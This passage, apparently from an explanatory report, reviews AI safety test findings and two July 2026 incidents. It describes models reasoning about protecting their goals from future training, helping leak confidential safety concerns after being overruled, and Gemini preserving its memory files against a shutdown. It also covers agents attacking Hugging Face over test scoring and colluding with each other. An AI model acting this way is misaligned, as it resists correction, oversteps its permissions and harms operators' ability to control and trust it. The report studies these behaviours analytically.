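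Some of Opus 4.8's written reasoning described the label as a way of training future versions of itself. This resembles Bostrom's instrumental goal of keeping one's final goals unchanged, which could also give a model a reason to escape. Other reasoning was about protecting refusals in general and didn't mention the model's own future. The experiment doesn't show which concern was stronger. It also doesn't show that Claude models are more prone to this than other models, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to consider morally important.

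In the scenario about confidential information, Claude Opus 4.5 had raised a safety concern inside a fictional version of Anthropic, and the leadership told it to drop the matter. It later helped a hesitant employee take the concern to outsiders. Its apparent motive was to correct a misleading safety claim. Models seldom disclosed confidential information directly in this scenario. The highest rate was 3 of 20 runs, for Claude Opus 4.7.

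Another scenario, in an appendix, did involve shutdown. Gemini had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down, but it wrote that it could not risk deletion and preserved its own memory files against the operator's wishes. Unclear instructions don't explain this well, and neither does an unfinished task, because the operator had asked it to wind up its work. It looks more like a drive than the behaviour in the maths test does. But Lynch and colleagues don't report how often it happened, and they modelled the scenario on a widely reported incident with an unruly AI agent, which may have encouraged Gemini to play that character.

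All these rates depend on the scenarios used. Lynch and colleagues adjusted theirs until some models misbehaved, so a model with a low rate may misbehave more often in a version they didn't test. A high rate shows that the behaviour recurs in that scenario, but not that it is common in ordinary use.

### Two incidents outside the fiction

In July 2026, agents in two safety tests acted against real organisations. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored, and were also inclined to help one another. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute did not yet know in August how far the agent in its own test had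 believed the situation was fictional.

The OpenAI agents had a derived reason to care about the scoring, since they wanted to pass. Their readiness to help one another is harder to explain this way, because some of them risked failing their own tasks for the sake of the group. Role-play could explain what the agent in the British test did if it believed the situation was fictional, but it is a much weaker explanation if the agent understood that its actions were real.
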